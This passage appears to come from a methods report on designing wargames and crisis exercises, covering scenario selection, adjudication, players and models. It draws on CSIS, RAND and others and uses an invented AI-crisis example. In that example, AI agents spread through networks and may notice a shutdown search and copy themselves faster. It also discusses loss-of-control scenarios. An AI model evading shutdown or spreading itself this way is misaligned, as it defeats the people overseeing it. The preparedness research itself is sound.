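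The lists can grow as the work proceeds. The RAND team added some factors during the analysis and kept an entry for "potential surprises" under every heading in X. Players can also add to the lists. Several people with experience of operations in the Pacific told the CSIS team that the United States always has submarines in the Philippine Sea, and the team changed the starting forces to match.

### The invented crisis in full

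In the invented example, AI agents are spreading through a country's networks, and the government has to decide how much to shut down and when. It does not know whether the agents will spread slowly or fast, whether engineers will identify the cause within a day or only after a week, or whether the firms that run the networks will cooperate. These three uncertainties, with two possibilities each, combine into eight futures.

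| Future | Spread | Cause identified | Firms cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Slow | Within a day | Yes |
| 2 | Slow | Within a day | No |
| 3 | Slow | After a week | Yes |
| 4 | Slow | After a week | No |
| 5 | Fast | Within a day | Yes |
| 6 | Fast | Within a day | No |
| 7 | Fast | After a week | Yes |
| 8 | Fast | After a week | No |

The government is considering three strategies. Strategy A is an immediate broad shutdown. Strategy B is a targeted shutdown once engineers know the cause. Strategy C is an immediate targeted shutdown that relies on the government's prior agreements with the firms. The outcome rules determine how much each strategy loses in each future.

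Cooperation is awkward to classify even in this small set-up. It belongs in X only if it is outside the government's control, but the purpose of strategy C is to make firms more cooperative. If the designer assumed that every firm with an agreement would honor it, strategy C would never be tested in futures 2, 4, 6 and 8, and it would look better than the other strategies by definition. In the invented example, "cooperate" therefore means that firms act when the government calls on them, and a firm that has signed an agreement may still stall.

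Using only two settings per factor also leaves out what happens between them. In the simpler version of the invented example, a sweep after a 24-hour delay worked only if the number of infected machines took at least about 7.2 hours to double. Playing the game with doubling times of 6 and 24 hours would show that speed matters, but not where the threshold is. A quick computer model can find the threshold before the game is played, and the designer can then choose one setting on either side of it.

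The designer must also decide what the players know. Real officials would not know on the first morning whether they were in future 1 or future 8. If players learn from the scenario that spread is fast and that engineers will need a week, they will choose a strategy using knowledge that nobody would have in a crisis. The organizers can withhold the settings and give every group the same first briefing, so that the futures diverge only as reports come in.

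### Which futures to play

Planners who prepare for a single future can expect the right kind of crisis and still be unready for the form it takes. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins et al., 2026) gives the example of Britain, where an influenza pandemic topped the government's risk register from 2008 to 2020. The preparations did not allow for transmission by people without symptoms, a defining feature of COVID-19. A game designer who plays only one version of an AI crisis takes the same risk.

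Playing every combination is the most informative choice. In the invented example, that takes eight plays, or 24 if the organizers want to see each of the three strategies in each future. For the 24 plays, they would have to assign the strategies, because players who are free to choose may never try strategy C. Playing all eight futures gives the organizers four separate comparisons for the effect of cooperation, between futures 1 and 2, 3 and 4, 5 and 6, and 7 and 8. The organizers' settings within each pair differ only in cooperation.

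Many organizers cannot run all eight plays. Futures 1, 4, 6 and 7 are a reasonable substitute because they include every pair of settings once. For example, slow spread occurs once with an early diagnosis and once with a late one, and fast spread occurs once with cooperating firms and once with uncooperative ones. Any problem that arises whenever two particular conditions coincide therefore has one chance to appear.

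The drawback of the half set is that it confounds some explanations, meaning that the organizers cannot tell them apart. Suppose that strategy B succeeds in future 1 of the invented example and fails in futures 4, 6 and 7. Future 1 has no difficulties, and each of the other three has exactly two. The strategy may fail under any single difficulty, or it may cope with one and fail only under two. The organizers would judge the plan very differently in these two cases, but they skipped the plays in futures 2, 3 and 5 that would distinguish them. In statistical terms, the effect of each factor is mixed up with the joint effect of the other two. For example, comparing the plays with cooperating firms (1 and 7) with the others (4 and 6) also compares futures where speed and diagnosis are both easy or both hard with futures where only one of them is hard.

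The half set also leaves out future 8, in which everything goes wrong. The other half, futures 2, 3, 5 and 8, also contains every pair of settings, and it includes the worst future and the three with a single difficulty. An agency that mainly wants to know what would break its plan may prefer that half. But it would then have no play in which everything is easy, so it could miss that its plan fails for reasons unrelated to the three factors.

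Another method is to choose the plays at random. This keeps the designer's preferences from influencing the choice, and it suits computer studies, which may have many factors and whole ranges of values for them. Analysts often use Latin hypercube sampling, which divides the range of each factor into equal slices and draws once from every slice. Simple random choice works poorly with very few plays, because there are too few for chance imbalances to even out as they do over hundreds of computer runs. If the organizers of the invented game drew four different futures at random for their four days of play, only 2 of the 70 possible draws would contain every pair of settings, and 6 of the 70 would leave one factor unchanged throughout, for example with slow spread in all four plays.

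All these methods treat the futures as equally interesting. RAND researchers suggested a sharper test. Ideally, the collection includes every plausible future that could defeat any of the strategies under consideration, by at least one party's standard of failure. By this test, a crisis game also needs mild futures, because playing only frightening ones will make drastic strategies look good. Future 1 of the invented example belongs in the game, despite looking too mild to include, because it is the future in which an immediate, broad shutdown is easiest to condemn as an overreaction.

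### New players or new assumptions

Suppose the organizers of the invented game have money for four plays. If they run future 5 four times, with a different group each time, they will learn something about how much groups differ under the same assumptions, but they will cover only one of the eight futures. If they instead run futures 1, 4, 6 and 7 once each, they will cover half of the futures, but when two plays turn out differently, they will not know whether the assumptions or the people caused the difference.

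The CSIS team ran into this problem with two plays that differed only in the assumed competence of Taiwan's ground forces. One group fired its missiles as quickly as possible and the other conserved them. Anyone comparing the figures might have concluded that the quality of the Taiwanese army affects how fast missiles run out, but the difference came from the players' choices. In another play, the Chinese player tried to defend the mainland coast while invading Taiwan, and lost the invasion fleet in the first turn. Cancian and colleagues point out that this play alone would have led them to a highly erroneous conclusion, since repeated plays with other Chinese strategies showed it to be an outlier.

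With a budget of eight plays, organizers can compromise by running each future in the half set twice, with different groups. If two groups playing the same future differ as much as groups playing different futures, the organizers have no basis for attributing the differences between futures to the assumptions.

Repetition also matters for rare behavior. Suppose that in one scenario of the invented game, an official has a 10 percent chance of leaking the crisis to a newspaper in each play. The chance of at least one leak in four plays is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 percent. It takes seven plays to make a leak more likely than not, and 29 to make the chance 95 percent. The absence of a behavior from a few plays is therefore weak evidence that it won't occur in others. Even something that happens in half of all plays would be absent from a set of four about 6 percent of the time.

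That 10 percent describes how often players from a particular pool, given a particular scenario and set of rules, would leak. The chance that a real official would leak is a different number, and more plays do not bring the organizers any closer to it. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) compares this problem to a butcher who weighs the same steak a hundred times with a thumb on the scale and gets a very precise but inaccurate answer. It makes the comparison about games in which AI models replace the players, where such false precision is easy to produce because hundreds of plays take only hours.

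A small experiment by League and Dawson of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory shows how easily a designer can vary the wrong thing. They put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed states with a long-standing border dispute, and the states avoided war. The states avoided war again when the experimenters gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. In a third set-up, the experimenters told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons. A line in the players' instructions had mattered more than the military balance, which was the obvious uncertainty to vary.

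An earlier study had reported tactical nuclear use in 95 percent of its simulations. The two analysts' study differed from it in at least two ways. Their players at first set their own goals, and they wrote their moves freely instead of picking from a menu. The analysts ran only a few plays of each set-up, so they do not claim to know what caused their results. They propose a few hundred plays with a single AI model and a single scenario, varying only those two factors. Organizers of human games cannot run hundreds of plays, but they can list the players' instructions among the possible explanations for a result. A minister whose role sheet begins with protecting the economy may well reject a broad shutdown that the same person would have ordered under a different sheet.

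### Twenty-four plays out of 33.5 million

For its games, the CSIS team identified 25 assumptions that could each take two values, which gives 2²⁵, or about 33.5 million, possible futures. Each game took a group of players roughly a day, so playing every future in sequence would take about 92,000 years. The team ran 24 games. Three used the base case, in which every assumption had the value the team thought most likely, and the other 21 changed one or more assumptions to a less likely but plausible value. The team looked for assumptions that were both very uncertain and likely to affect the result.

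The team discovered one of the most important uncertainties only by playing. The JASSM-ER, an American air-launched missile designed for land targets, might or might not be able to hit moving ships by 2026. The base case assumed that it could, to a limited degree. After several plays, the team saw how much depended on this assumption. A close look at the published evidence did not settle the matter, so the team began to run plays in which the missile could not hit ships.

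An appendix lists the settings for each of the 24 plays, which cover 16 different futures. Twelve futures were played once, and the other four were played two to four times each. The base case was played three times, and the future in which only the missile assumption changed was played four times. The results chapter groups the plays somewhat differently, and its counts by type add up to more than 24, so the appendix is safer to rely on.

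The cleanest comparison in the series is between the base case and the plays that changed only the missile. The base case produced two decisive Chinese defeats and one stalemate that was going against China. The results chapter reports three plays with the missile assumption changed, which produced one decisive defeat and two stalemates going against China. The results differ by only one play, and a different group of players could easily have produced that difference. The stockpile figures are better evidence that the missile matters, because a reader can follow the reasoning without trusting the game. In every base-case play, the American side used up its stock of about 450 purpose-built long-range anti-ship missiles within a week. There would be about 3,650 JASSM-ERs in 2026, so it matters a great deal whether they can do the same job.

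The effects of the other assumptions are harder to isolate. According to the appendix, the missile could not hit ships in 19 of the 24 plays. Taiwan's forces were slow to react to the invasion in 12 of those 19 plays and in none of the other five, so no play shows the effect of a slow reaction when the missile could hit ships. Cancian and colleagues concluded that slow reactions had a large impact. They may well be right, but the conclusion rests on their judgment of how the plays unfolded. They do not claim to have identified causes as an experiment would, and they treat the figures from each play as illustrations.

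In principle, eight futures would be enough to include every combination of settings for any two of 25 two-valued assumptions, so a different plan could have covered more combinations with fewer plays. But some of the resulting wars would have been implausible, and eight plays could not separate the effects of 25 assumptions. The CSIS team preferred futures that experts would find plausible and that made a coherent story, which is defensible for a study meant to persuade policymakers.

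According to the chapter on method, the rules also changed slightly during the project as players with relevant experience offered corrections, although in the summary the rules are the same from the first play to the last. If the plays are numbered in the order they took place, the base case came first and most of the pessimistic futures came later. Some of the difference between them could then come from the rule changes, or from a staff that had learned to play better. Mixing the order of the futures would have guarded against this without adding any plays.

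China had not won outright in any of the pessimistic futures, so for one of the last plays the team asked what it would take for China to win if Taiwan resisted and the United States intervened. They devised a future, named Ragnarok, in which Japan stayed neutral and American bombers could not attack the invasion fleet effectively. China won that play. The team considered this future unlikely, but it showed which conditions their main conclusion depended on. RAND researchers similarly advised analysts to look for futures in which a strategy fails.

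The team's choice of futures also affects how to read the headline result that the defenders won in most scenarios. The team ran so many pessimistic plays because the base case had gone well for the defenders and it wanted to see whether that result would hold up. The share of plays that China lost therefore partly reflects what the team chose to test. CSIS later ran 26 plays of a game about a Chinese blockade, again across many scenarios, according to CSIS's *Report Launch*. Around two dozen plays may be close to the most a funded research institute can run, and if the designers of an AI crisis game use them all on one future, they will have no results under other assumptions to compare.

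### A library of AI crises

Mengesha and colleagues wanted to find out what a government would have to be able to do in an AI crisis. They did not build a game, but like a game designer, they had to choose among crises without knowing which are likely. They warn against careless selection with an example from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency, which helped to prepare the country for disasters with a set of 15 planning scenarios. Twelve of the 15 concerned terrorism, which skewed the list of capabilities that officials derived from them. If planners rank capabilities by the share of scenarios in which they help, a capability useful only against terrorists can score 12 out of 15, while one that is essential in all the other disasters scores 3.

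Their remedy is to commit to the dimensions of variation in advance and publish them. They chose four classes of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, AI combined with biology, and AI combined with cyber operations. Each class has three axes with two poles each, which gives eight combinations. The axes for loss of control are whether access to the AI capability is concentrated or diffuse, whether the harm is tangible or intangible, and whether the AI has gone through recursive self-improvement, meaning that it has helped to build more capable versions of itself. They then looked for a scenario to fit each combination. Filling every combination would give 32 scenarios, but the paper gives the total as 28 in one place and 29 in another, so they presumably found no scenario for some combinations.

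This is the full set of combinations from the invented example, repeated four times. It makes the bias visible but does not remove it. When several scenarios fitted one combination, the team chose the more severe. It also preferred crises with a clear trigger or tangible harm, because they are easier to assess. The gradual loss of control that the Institute for Security and Technology expects has no clear trigger, so a library built this way is likely to underrepresent it. A game designer would have the same preference, since a crisis that builds over ten years is hard to play in a day.

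The team listed 65 capabilities, each described as a function applied to a target, such as containing deployed models. It had time to rate only 13, each at most twice. For every scenario, the raters judged whether the capability applied, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They then scored its effectiveness and side effects on three-point scales. Finally, they ranked the capabilities under five decision rules a government might adopt.

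| Decision rule | A capability counts in a scenario if |
|---|---|
| No-regret | It helps at least partly, without severe side effects |
| Decisive-only | It changes the course of the crisis, without severe side effects |
| Do-no-harm | It helps at least partly and costs only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | It helps at least partly and has no substitute |
| Worst-case | It meets the load-bearing test in an existential scenario |

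Most of the rules produced nearly the same order. Mobilizing institutions and acting jointly with other countries came at or near the top almost every time. The exception was the decisive-only rule, under which mobilizing institutions counted in just 4 percent of scenarios and containing deployed models rose to first with 32 percent. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that if the agreement among the rules holds for a full set of ratings, a government could start preparing before it has settled how much risk to accept.

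That would be a valuable result, but the rules agree partly because they overlap. Four of the five count any capability that helps "at least partly", so they draw heavily on the same ratings. The other rule sets a stricter standard of effectiveness, and it is the only one that gives a different order. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the five rules were unrelated.

The team acknowledges other limits and treats its rankings as tentative because of them. A full matrix of 65 capabilities and 28 scenarios has 1,820 cells, so having several raters score each cell would require thousands of expert judgments. The ratings reflect the raters' prior beliefs, especially where no government has ever acted. Giving every scenario equal weight is not neutral, because kinds of scenario that appear more often in the library then count for more. The method shows which capabilities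 a generic competent government would need, but not which ones any actual government has, and it does not specify when to act.

They tentatively found that some loss-of-control scenarios needed as many as 12 of the 13 rated capabilities at once, with no substitute for any of them. If that is right, a play may stop at the first missing capability, such as a legal power that nobody holds, leaving the rest of the plan untested. The organizers could record the gap, grant the players the missing capability, and carry on.

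The library's axes describe the kind of threat but not the speed of spread or the cooperation of firms, on which the choice between the invented strategies A, B and C depends. Covering both would mean combining the eight possible loss-of-control scenarios with the eight invented futures, which makes 64 scenarios before assigning strategies or repeating plays. With a dozen plays, it is sensible to fix one kind of threat, name it in the report's title, and use the plays to vary the factors that affect the choice of strategy.

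## Setting the outcome rules and choosing the players

After choosing the scenarios, the designer decides how to adjudicate the players' moves. RAND's *How Can Wargaming Improve Government Response to Catastrophic Events?* (2020) describes wargames as abstracted models of national security problems, and adjudication is the part of the model that connects actions to consequences.

An umpire's ruling that a shutdown fails is based on the umpire's beliefs about AI agents, networks and firms. If five groups of players are reported to have "lost control", the report may therefore reflect one umpire's opinion counted five times. The Hoover Institution accordingly values wargames mainly for understanding the choices that lead to outcomes, not for data about the outcomes.

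### Rules, umpires and programs

Methods of adjudication differ in how much of this model an analyst can inspect and change.

| Method | What an analyst can inspect | What an analyst can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Every rule, before play begins | Any rule or number, in a new play |
| Umpire's judgment | Only the reasons that the umpire gives | The umpire, or the assumption the umpire has to apply |
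| Conventional program | The code and the inputs, if the organizers release them | Any setting, thousands of times on the same moves |
| Language model | Its instructions and the text of its rulings | The instructions or the model, many times on the same moves |

Fixed rules work well until a player tries something they don't cover. In SIGNAL, a wargame about nuclear escalation among three fictional countries, the rules define what each action requires and what it does. A similar rulebook or a conventional program for the invented crisis could specify how many machines one sweep can shut down, but it probably wouldn't cover a minister's offer to pay the firms for their losses.

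An umpire can rule on any move. In a simple tabletop exercise, the facilitator often does this alone. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) write in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* that larger games may use a "white cell", one or more people who only adjudicate, and that this can reassure players who doubt the facilitator's neutrality. But Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL*, object that white cells introduce bias and prevent researchers from repeating a game under exactly the same conditions. Matrix games reduce the problem by having people list reasons why an action would or would not succeed. This puts the arguments on record, though someone still has to weigh them.

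Language models can also rule on moves that nobody foresaw. In *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, Hogan and Brennen (2024) prompted one to combine the players' plans into a story of what happened next. Real crises include riots and accidents that no leader ordered, so they added the instruction "Include unexpected consequences." An analyst can read that instruction, delete it and compare the results. It is much harder to find out why the model produced one unexpected consequence rather than another, because a model's account of its own reasoning can be wrong, as League and Dawson warn.

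### Recording a ruling and trying another

An umpire's judgment is much easier to examine if the organizers prepare for it. Before play, they should write down the assumptions the umpire is likely to need that experts dispute, with at least one alternative to each. During play, the umpire should record the reason for every ruling. Afterwards, the organizers can rule again on the moves that mattered most, using the alternative assumptions.

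Elizabeth Bartels, then a doctoral candidate at RAND's graduate school, complained in *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame* (War on the Rocks, 2016) that reports too often give a game's findings without its design. She advised designers to document their logic so that others can check it, and to explain any rule they change during play. Her example was Millennium Challenge, a famously unsuccessful US wargame that people in the field cite for its unexplained rule changes. Players who see such changes lose faith in the designers and the results.

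Suppose the players in the invented crisis are in future 7, where the agents spread fast, engineers need a week to find the cause, and the firms cooperate. The agents occupy 10 machines at the first report, and the number doubles every 6 hours. After 12 hours, when the agents occupy 40 machines, the players order a targeted shutdown under their agreements with the firms. The firms need another 6 hours to trace the accounts, and can then shut down at most 100 machines at once. The umpire rules that the shutdown fails, and records as the reason that the agents will notice the search and copy themselves faster.

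Under the rival assumption that the agents do not react, the 40 machines become 80 by the time the firms act, and the shutdown works. If the agents react and start to double every 3 hours, there are 160 machines and the shutdown fails. The players give the same order at the same moment in both versions.

The organizers can also calculate the doubling time at which the ruling changes. If the doubling time during the search is T hours, the firms will face 40 × 2^(6/T) machines, which exceeds 100 when T is less than about 4.5. In this invented model, the umpire's ruling is therefore right only if agents that notice a search can cut their doubling time from 6 hours to below about 4.5. Engineers could investigate whether agents can do this, but a bare statement that the shutdown failed would give them nothing to investigate.

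Changing a ruling on paper changes the result of one move, but not what the players did next. Suppose that when they heard that the targeted shutdown had failed, they ordered a broad one, which cut off several hospitals. They would have had no reason to do this if the targeted shutdown had worked, so the rest of the play only shows how they behaved in a world where the agents react. To learn how they would behave under the other ruling, the organizers have to return to hour 18, announce that the shutdown worked, and let people play on. Military organizations already do something similar, which *AI and Wargaming* (Goodman, Risi and Lucas, 2020) calls plan variation testing. They take a single scenario, sometimes from part of a larger game, and often run it several times to study the points where human decisions matter.

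Replaying from a branch point is difficult because the original players know how the story went the first time, and new players have not lived through the first 18 hours. One solution is to fill every role twice from the start and split the players into two rooms at the branch point. One group hears that the shutdown failed, and the other hears that it worked.

Replaying a game with different rulings takes too many resources to do often. Ten rulings with two possible answers each would produce 1,024 paths. A ruling is worth replaying only if experts dispute the assumption behind it and a different ruling would change the game's main conclusion.

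### A wargame without an umpire

Designers can also leave adjudication out. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) did so in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* to compare the decisions of 580 players in 115 teams. They wanted to know how the ability to hack the systems that control nuclear weapons would affect decisions in a crisis.

Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of the same fictional country, which was in a dispute over a border region with an equally strong nuclear-armed neighbor. The researchers randomly assigned the teams to four groups, which differed only in whether a team had an "exploit", a way to disable the neighbor's nuclear command system, and whether it had a "vulnerability", meaning that the neighbor could disable the team's own system.

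The teams chose from 16 listed actions and described their strategy in their own words, and each player answered a survey. Most teams then did the same for a more severe scenario, in which the neighbor had invaded and was considering a nuclear strike. No opponent replied to their plans and no umpire ruled on them, so every team in a group faced the same situation.

| Group | Put nuclear forces on alert, milder scenario | Used nuclear weapons, severe scenario |
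|---|---|---|
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| Exploit only | 41% | 21% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

Many players whose team had only the vulnerability said it made them more cautious about nuclear weapons, because they doubted that their own would work. Much of the earlier literature had predicted that vulnerability would be the main danger, since a government that fears losing control of its weapons might fire them first. Some vulnerable teams created a less obvious danger by giving launch authority to lower commanders or to automated systems, which would make an accidental launch more likely. Schneider and her coauthors concluded that the greater risk came from overconfidence in the exploit, which encouraged teams to attack the neighbor's nuclear forces.

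The result on nuclear use is fairly strong. All the teams that used nuclear weapons had the exploit, and there were roughly nine of them if the four groups were about equal in size. If the exploit made no difference, the chance of this would be well under 1 percent. The difference in nuclear alerts is weaker evidence, because chance alone would produce one that large about one time in five. The difference between 21 and 11 percent is probably about six teams against three, too few to show whether adding a vulnerability to an exploit makes teams more careful.

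It is harder to establish that the teams were overconfident. Their briefing said the exploit had "a high probability of success", so a team that relied on it may simply have believed the briefing. The exploit also never failed, because there was no adjudication. Two other findings are better evidence of overconfidence. The briefing described the vulnerability in nearly the same words and said it was unclear how to repair it, yet many teams planned to do so. In the severe scenario, slightly more than 30 percent of the teams without an exploit included one in their plans anyway.

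The researchers wondered whether a stronger or weaker neighbor would change the results, but they could not vary the balance of power because a third two-valued condition would have left only about 14 teams in each of eight groups. They asked about it in the survey instead, which shows what players think they would have done. Other limits came from design choices. The exploit was always extremely powerful because the researchers wanted to test a worst case. The milder scenario always came first. Among teams with only the exploit, its use rose from 45 percent in the milder scenario to 82 percent in the severe one, but some of those teams had deliberately saved it for later, so the greater danger does not explain the whole increase.

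### What players add to a parameter sweep

A parameter sweep runs a model across many settings of its listed factors, so it cannot produce an unlisted response such as the lawyer's refusal. Players can also invent whole strategies. One team in the cyber-nuclear game turned a weakness in its defenses into a threat. It allowed lower commanders to launch nuclear weapons if the neighbor hacked the command system, and planned to tell the neighbor so.

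Players also misread things, as real officials do. Many teams made a port in the disputed region central to their goals, although the researchers had mentioned it only in the background booklet. In the invented crisis, a minister might hear "targeted shutdown", assume that no hospital will lose service, and quickly approve the order, then reverse it as soon as the first hospital calls. A sweep over spread, diagnosis and cooperation does not include such a reversal.

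People also react to each other. One player reported that teammates had "overruled and impeached" them for wanting to use nuclear weapons, an argument that could not occur in a model that treats the government as a single decision maker. In the invented game, one firm might stall because it sees a competitor stalling and does not want to lose customers by acting alone. The designer had entered cooperation as a single yes or no for all the firms. After seeing this in play, the designer would have to let cooperation spread or collapse during the crisis.

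A questionnaire would be a much cheaper way to collect human decisions. Schneider and colleagues compared an online version of their game with a survey using the same scenario. Of the game's players, 97.5 percent answered questions about the scenario correctly, against 73 percent of survey respondents. Players apparently pay closer attention, which makes their choices more informative about the scenario the designer intended to test, but they might still choose differently in reality.

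### Why players' choices may not carry over

People with the same background tend to have the same blind spots, and recruiting more of them does not help. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recruited most of their groups by word of mouth, so the players came largely from circles already interested in AI risk. The cyber-nuclear game had more varied players overall, but those in the Norway and Argentina sessions were mainly naval officers. If every official in the invented game came from the same ministry, the organizers might never see how a health minister responds to a plan that disconnects hospitals.

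Players may also guess what the organizers believe. Someone who knows that the organizers worry about losing control of AI may steer the game toward that ending, or look for the response the organizers would admire. Schneider and her coauthors generally advertised their game as an "international crisis" game to avoid encouraging cyber attacks, though some advertisements mentioned new technologies. An AI crisis game can also have a neutral title, but players will learn the subject once the briefing mentions an AI agent. Letchford and colleagues recommend limiting contact between researchers and players, and offering some actions that would support the hypothesis and some that would not.

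A player acting as a minister can shut down half the country's networks without risking a real job. League and Dawson think games give players a strong bias toward action. If so, players in the invented crisis will choose an immediate shutdown (strategy A or C) more readily than real ministers would, and will seldom wait for the engineers, as strategy B requires. Finding that few groups waited would then be weak evidence about governments, and it would be more informative if many groups waited despite this bias.

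Players also learn from earlier plays, so a group that has already lost to fast-spreading agents will order a shutdown sooner next time, even if the new scenario calls for patience. Using new players avoids this problem if they have not heard about the earlier plays. When suitable players, such as former ministers, are scarce, the organizers should at least record who has played before, so that readers do not mistake the effects of experience for effects of the scenario.

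### Controlled comparison or open invention

The restrictions that made 115 teams comparable also removed much of what human players contribute. No team had to respond to a clever opponent or deal with the consequences of its plan. SIGNAL's designers faced a similar choice between a realistic scenario and one simple enough to show what caused a result. People have played SIGNAL hundreds of times, but its designers acknowledge that it lacks the immersion of a tactical wargame and the contact with professional policymakers that a seminar game can offer.

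Which of these matters more depends on the game's purpose. In her 2020 dissertation, *Building Better Games for National Security Policy Analysis*, Bartels distinguished four types of game that can inform policy. According to Hogan and Brennen, the types differ in whether they aim to understand a problem or address it, and in whether the research is at an early or mature stage. The table lists each type's purpose as Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarize it, a possible use in the invented crisis, and a suitable way to adjudicate the game.

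| Type | Purpose | Use in the invented AI crisis | Suitable adjudication |
|---|---|---|---|
| System exploration | Draw out experts' ideas of how a problem works and may develop | Engineers and officials work out how agents might spread | An umpire who records the competing arguments |
| Alternative conditions | Compare decisions under different conditions | Some teams have agreements with the firms and others do not | Fixed rules, or none |
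| Innovation | Find options that break with current practice | Players look for new ways to win the firms' cooperation | An umpire who can rule on any move |
| Evaluation | Judge players' actions against a standard | A ministry tests whether officials can issue a lawful order within a day | Fixed rules and a standard set before play |

The cyber-nuclear game is a clear case of the alternative-conditions type, and people are most likely to mistake percentages for forecasts in this kind of game. Bartels advised sponsors to "learn from wargames, rather than prove with wargames", and thought that anyone who wants a number should usually choose another method. Her caution applies fully to the finding that 21 percent of exploit-only teams used nuclear weapons. The differences between the four groups are more useful because many of the game's artificial features affected all the groups alike, though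 the differences could be larger or smaller among real leaders.

It makes sense to begin with open games for an AI crisis, because nobody yet has a reliable list of what governments, firms and AI agents might do, and a controlled comparison between badly chosen options wastes many players. Bartels also argued that games are most valuable within a "cycle of research", where each study takes up questions from the one before. The invented agency could start with two or three open plays and an umpire who records every reason. If firms kept finding excuses to ignore their agreements, the agency could then give dozens of small teams a three-hour version, with each team running a firm that has just received a shutdown order. Half the firms would have signed an agreement that pays for their losses, and the other half one that does not. The form should still let teams explain their decisions, in case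 some find an excuse the agency has not heard before.

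## Connecting human play to a computer model

Even if the invented agency runs a few open plays and then dozens of short ones, most futures will go unplayed. A computer model can cover them, but only if someone writes rules for how ministers, firms and rival governments make decisions. Players can supply material for those rules. Analysts can then run the rules through thousands of futures and show people the strangest results, which they may recognize or find absurd.

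### RAND's automated war games

In 1979 the US Department of Defense asked for new ways to analyze nuclear strategy because it had concluded that existing studies were too often shallow. *The Rand Strategy Assessment Center* (Davis and Winnefeld, 1983) described RAND's response, which was to automate the war game. Games with human teams placed a nuclear exchange within a larger war and brought out issues that modelers often ignored, such as the role of third countries. But they were slow, undisciplined and impossible to reproduce, and each one typically covered a single scenario.

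RAND therefore wrote programs that could replace some or all of the teams. A "Red Agent" made decisions for the Soviet Union, a "Blue Agent" did so for the United States, and another program handled the remaining countries. A "Force Agent" took over part of the umpire's job by tracking military forces and computing the results of combat. With every position automated, analysts could do what they called multiscenario analysis, varying the strategies and habits of governments and the outcomes of battles. They could even program realistic mistakes, because the Red Agent chose plans by running a smaller game inside the main one, and the model of the United States in that smaller game could be wrong.

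National leaders were an especially uncertain part of this system, because nobody knew how Soviet or American leaders would behave in a nuclear crisis. *A New Methodology for Modeling National Command Level Decisionmaking in War Games* (Davis, Bankes and Kahan, 1986) described a way to model them that allowed for several versions of each, nicknamed "Ivans" and "Sams". An analyst began with a short essay on one Ivan's world view, strategy, values and temperament. The analyst then prepared a checklist, which covered matters such as willingness to use nuclear weapons, and decision trees for a few key situations. The last step was to write the program as a large set of if-then rules. One simple rule was that if NATO was mobilizing, this Ivan treated it as warning of a conventional war in Europe. The program could produce explanations of its decisions, and an analyst with modest programming skills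 could read the rules and change them.

Specialists who disagreed about the Soviet Union could therefore each have their own Ivan. Writing the rules also helped them find out what they disagreed about. Two analysts arguing over whether Soviet leaders would use nuclear weapons might discover that they agreed about what the leaders would do in a particular situation, but disagreed about how plausible that situation was.

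Davis and colleagues could not validate their models in the ordinary way because there had been very few superpower crises and no superpower war. They proposed other tests, such as whether a model usually performed as well as experienced human control teams, and whether it included the variables that people with high-level experience considered important. After several small seminar games, they judged that their prototypes went far toward capturing the issues that participants raised. They called this conclusion "inherently and unabashedly subjective". Even a rigorous comparison would have shown only that the prototypes behaved like people in games, which does not establish that they behaved like leaders in a real nuclear crisis.

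The models codified insights from human play, and most of the research still had a person or team in at least one position. Bennett and Davis (1984) reported in *The Role of Automated War Gaming in Strategic Analysis* that the prototype had raised "very challenging issues" about how to use people and machines together. By April 1986, Davis, Bankes and Kahan had not yet used their models of national leaders in an applied study.

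Bankes worked on both these war games and exploratory modeling at RAND, and both involve running many cases under rival assumptions, but the documents do not establish that one method grew out of the other. In the preface to his 1992 paper, Bankes traced his ideas to the Army project on intelligence and electronic warfare and did not name the war games. In the acknowledgments, he credited RAND's research on simulation in general. A later RAND timeline lists both multiscenario analysis, which it dates to 1983–1985, and exploratory analysis.

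### A crisis in Korea and a conflict in space

Davis later proposed a procedure for alternating between models and people, which he called model-game-model. In his 2017 Korean study, he drew the first model from theory and designed the game in Seoul around qualitative questions about which options leaders might consider, what criteria they would use to evaluate them, and what they would be uncertain about. The game confirmed many aspects of the model but revealed shortcomings, which led to a model with more options and considerations. Davis regarded this as one cycle and planned more.

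Bartels (2017), in *Adding Shots on Target*, describes what appears to be the same effort. A RAND team refined a model of crisis stability and escalation in Korea through a series of workshops and wargames, and she considered the result far more credible than the first sketch alone. A game is more reliable for finding what a model lacks than for confirming what it contains. If players agree with the model because they and the modelers learned the same theories of deterrence, their agreement is not independent evidence. But if a player proposes a feasible option that the model lacks, the model is incomplete, however artificial the game was.

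Davis recommends this order when a model already captures considerable knowledge but may be too narrow for the choices that real decision makers face. He considers other approaches more useful when no good model exists at the start, when the main aim is to find new ideas, or when stakeholders need to help build the model from the outset. All three conditions apply to some extent to AI crises. There is still no accepted model or reliable list of options, and a cloud company may reject a model of its behavior that it did not help build. The invented agency would therefore do better to build its model from the first open plays and then return to a game. The first model can be very small. In his 2022 chapter, Davis likewise related gaming to a conceptual model and a highly simplified computational one.

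RAND's study of conflict in space shows why it can help to run a game with human players before programming a computer model. The researchers had an initial game-theoretic model of how a budding conflict might escalate or die down, and wanted to identify the conditions that support deterrence. A program that could examine thousands of cases would be expensive, so they first checked whether the model resembled human behavior. As Bartels recounts, they designed a short manual game in which experts had to manage a conflict that could easily turn into a war in space. The researchers expected players to be more aggressive when they felt at a disadvantage. Players repeatedly worried that they needed to "appear strong" and escalated, as the model predicted.

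The players also took some actions to signal their intentions rather than for any operational effect. The designers had not included signaling in the model, and they decided at once that the model needed it.

Discovering the signals was probably worth more than the successful prediction, because the signals would have been missing from all of the thousands of runs. If League and Dawson are right that games bias players toward action, players may escalate whether or not they are at a disadvantage. A better test of the prediction would compare players who are behind with players who are ahead.

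Bartels also warns that replacing a human decision maker with a mathematical formula changes many things at once, so if the model's results differ from the game's, it is hard to say why. She advises researchers to make as few of these changes as possible and to document the ones they cannot avoid.

### From players' reasons to rules

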